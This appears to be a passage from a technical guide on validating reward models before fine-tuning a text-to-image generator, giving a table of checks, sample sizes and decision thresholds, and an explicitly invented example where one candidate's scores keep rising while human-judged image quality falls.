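| Best possible choice | 95.6% |

The retrained model's gain of 5.4 points has a 95% interval from 0.5 to 10.3, so its size is uncertain. The model's accuracy on reward benchmarks fell, so a developer who judged the retraining by those benchmarks would have rejected it. The object detector supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the reward model may have partly learned the detector's mistakes. Human labels would avoid this if the developer holds some out of the retraining for the next test.

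### A worked validation plan

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a text-to-image generator and has three candidate reward models. The plan below uses 600 prompts typical of the intended use. The developer generates images at the training settings, 64 each for 200 of the prompts and two each for the other 400, for a total of 13,600. Three annotators judge each comparison, and the majority decides. The margins of error are approximate, at the 95% level, and reflect the choice of prompts.

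| Check | Sample | Margin | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 600 pairs, one per prompt | ±4 points | Drop a candidate that trails the best by eight points or more |
| Spread and noise | 200 prompts, 8 images each, 4 scores per image | – | If the spread is less than twice the noise, average several passes, or drop the candidate if that is too slow |
| Flawed images | 100 pairs for each of five faults | ±10 points | If the clean image wins fewer than 60 of 100 pairs, add a separate check for that fault to the reward |
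| Best-of-64 | 200 prompts, each pick against a random image | ±7 points | Drop a candidate with a win rate below 57%, and add any recurring fault to the flaw test |
| Pilot runs | Two candidates, two seeds, three checkpoints, 200 prompts | ±7 points | Reject a candidate if its win rate falls clearly while its score rises |
| Relabelling | 400 pairs from the chosen policy | ±5 points | If accuracy is below 55%, stop there or retrain the reward model |

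The eight-point limit is a rule of thumb based on the published training runs. The limits of 60 and 57 are roughly the lowest results that guessing and sampling error can't explain.

With all three candidates in the best-of-64 test, the plan needs about 4,500 human comparisons, including 2,400 for the pilot runs. The total is about 3% of the number of pairs in ImageReward's dataset. A developer with less money could use one seed and two checkpoints, which would cut the pilot to 800 comparisons but make it easier to mistake chance for a real difference.

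In an invented example, candidates A, B and C have accuracies of 67%, 70% and 59%. The developer drops C because it trails B by 11 points. A is a vision-language model that writes out its grades, and the spread of its scores is only 1.2 times their noise, so the developer averages four passes, which raises the ratio to 2.4. B's scores have no noise, but B prefers the normal image to an oversaturated one in only 43 of 100 pairs, so the developer adds a penalty for extreme saturation to its score.

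In best-of-64, people prefer A's picks to random images 66% of the time and B's 71% of the time. Both pass, and the gap between them is too small to matter. The difference is larger in the pilot, where the generator trained with A has win rates against the original generator of 58%, 62% and 64% at the three checkpoints. The generator trained with B has win rates of 64%, 61% and 47%, with a similar fall for both seeds, even though B's scores for its images keep rising. Its images at the last checkpoint have normal colours but blank, blurred backgrounds, a fault the developer hadn't thought to include in the flaw test.

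The developer chooses A, although B had higher accuracy and better picks. On 400 new pairs from A's last checkpoint, A is right 61% of the time, so its score is still useful and training can continue. The developer will run the next human comparison when A's average score has risen by the same amount again.
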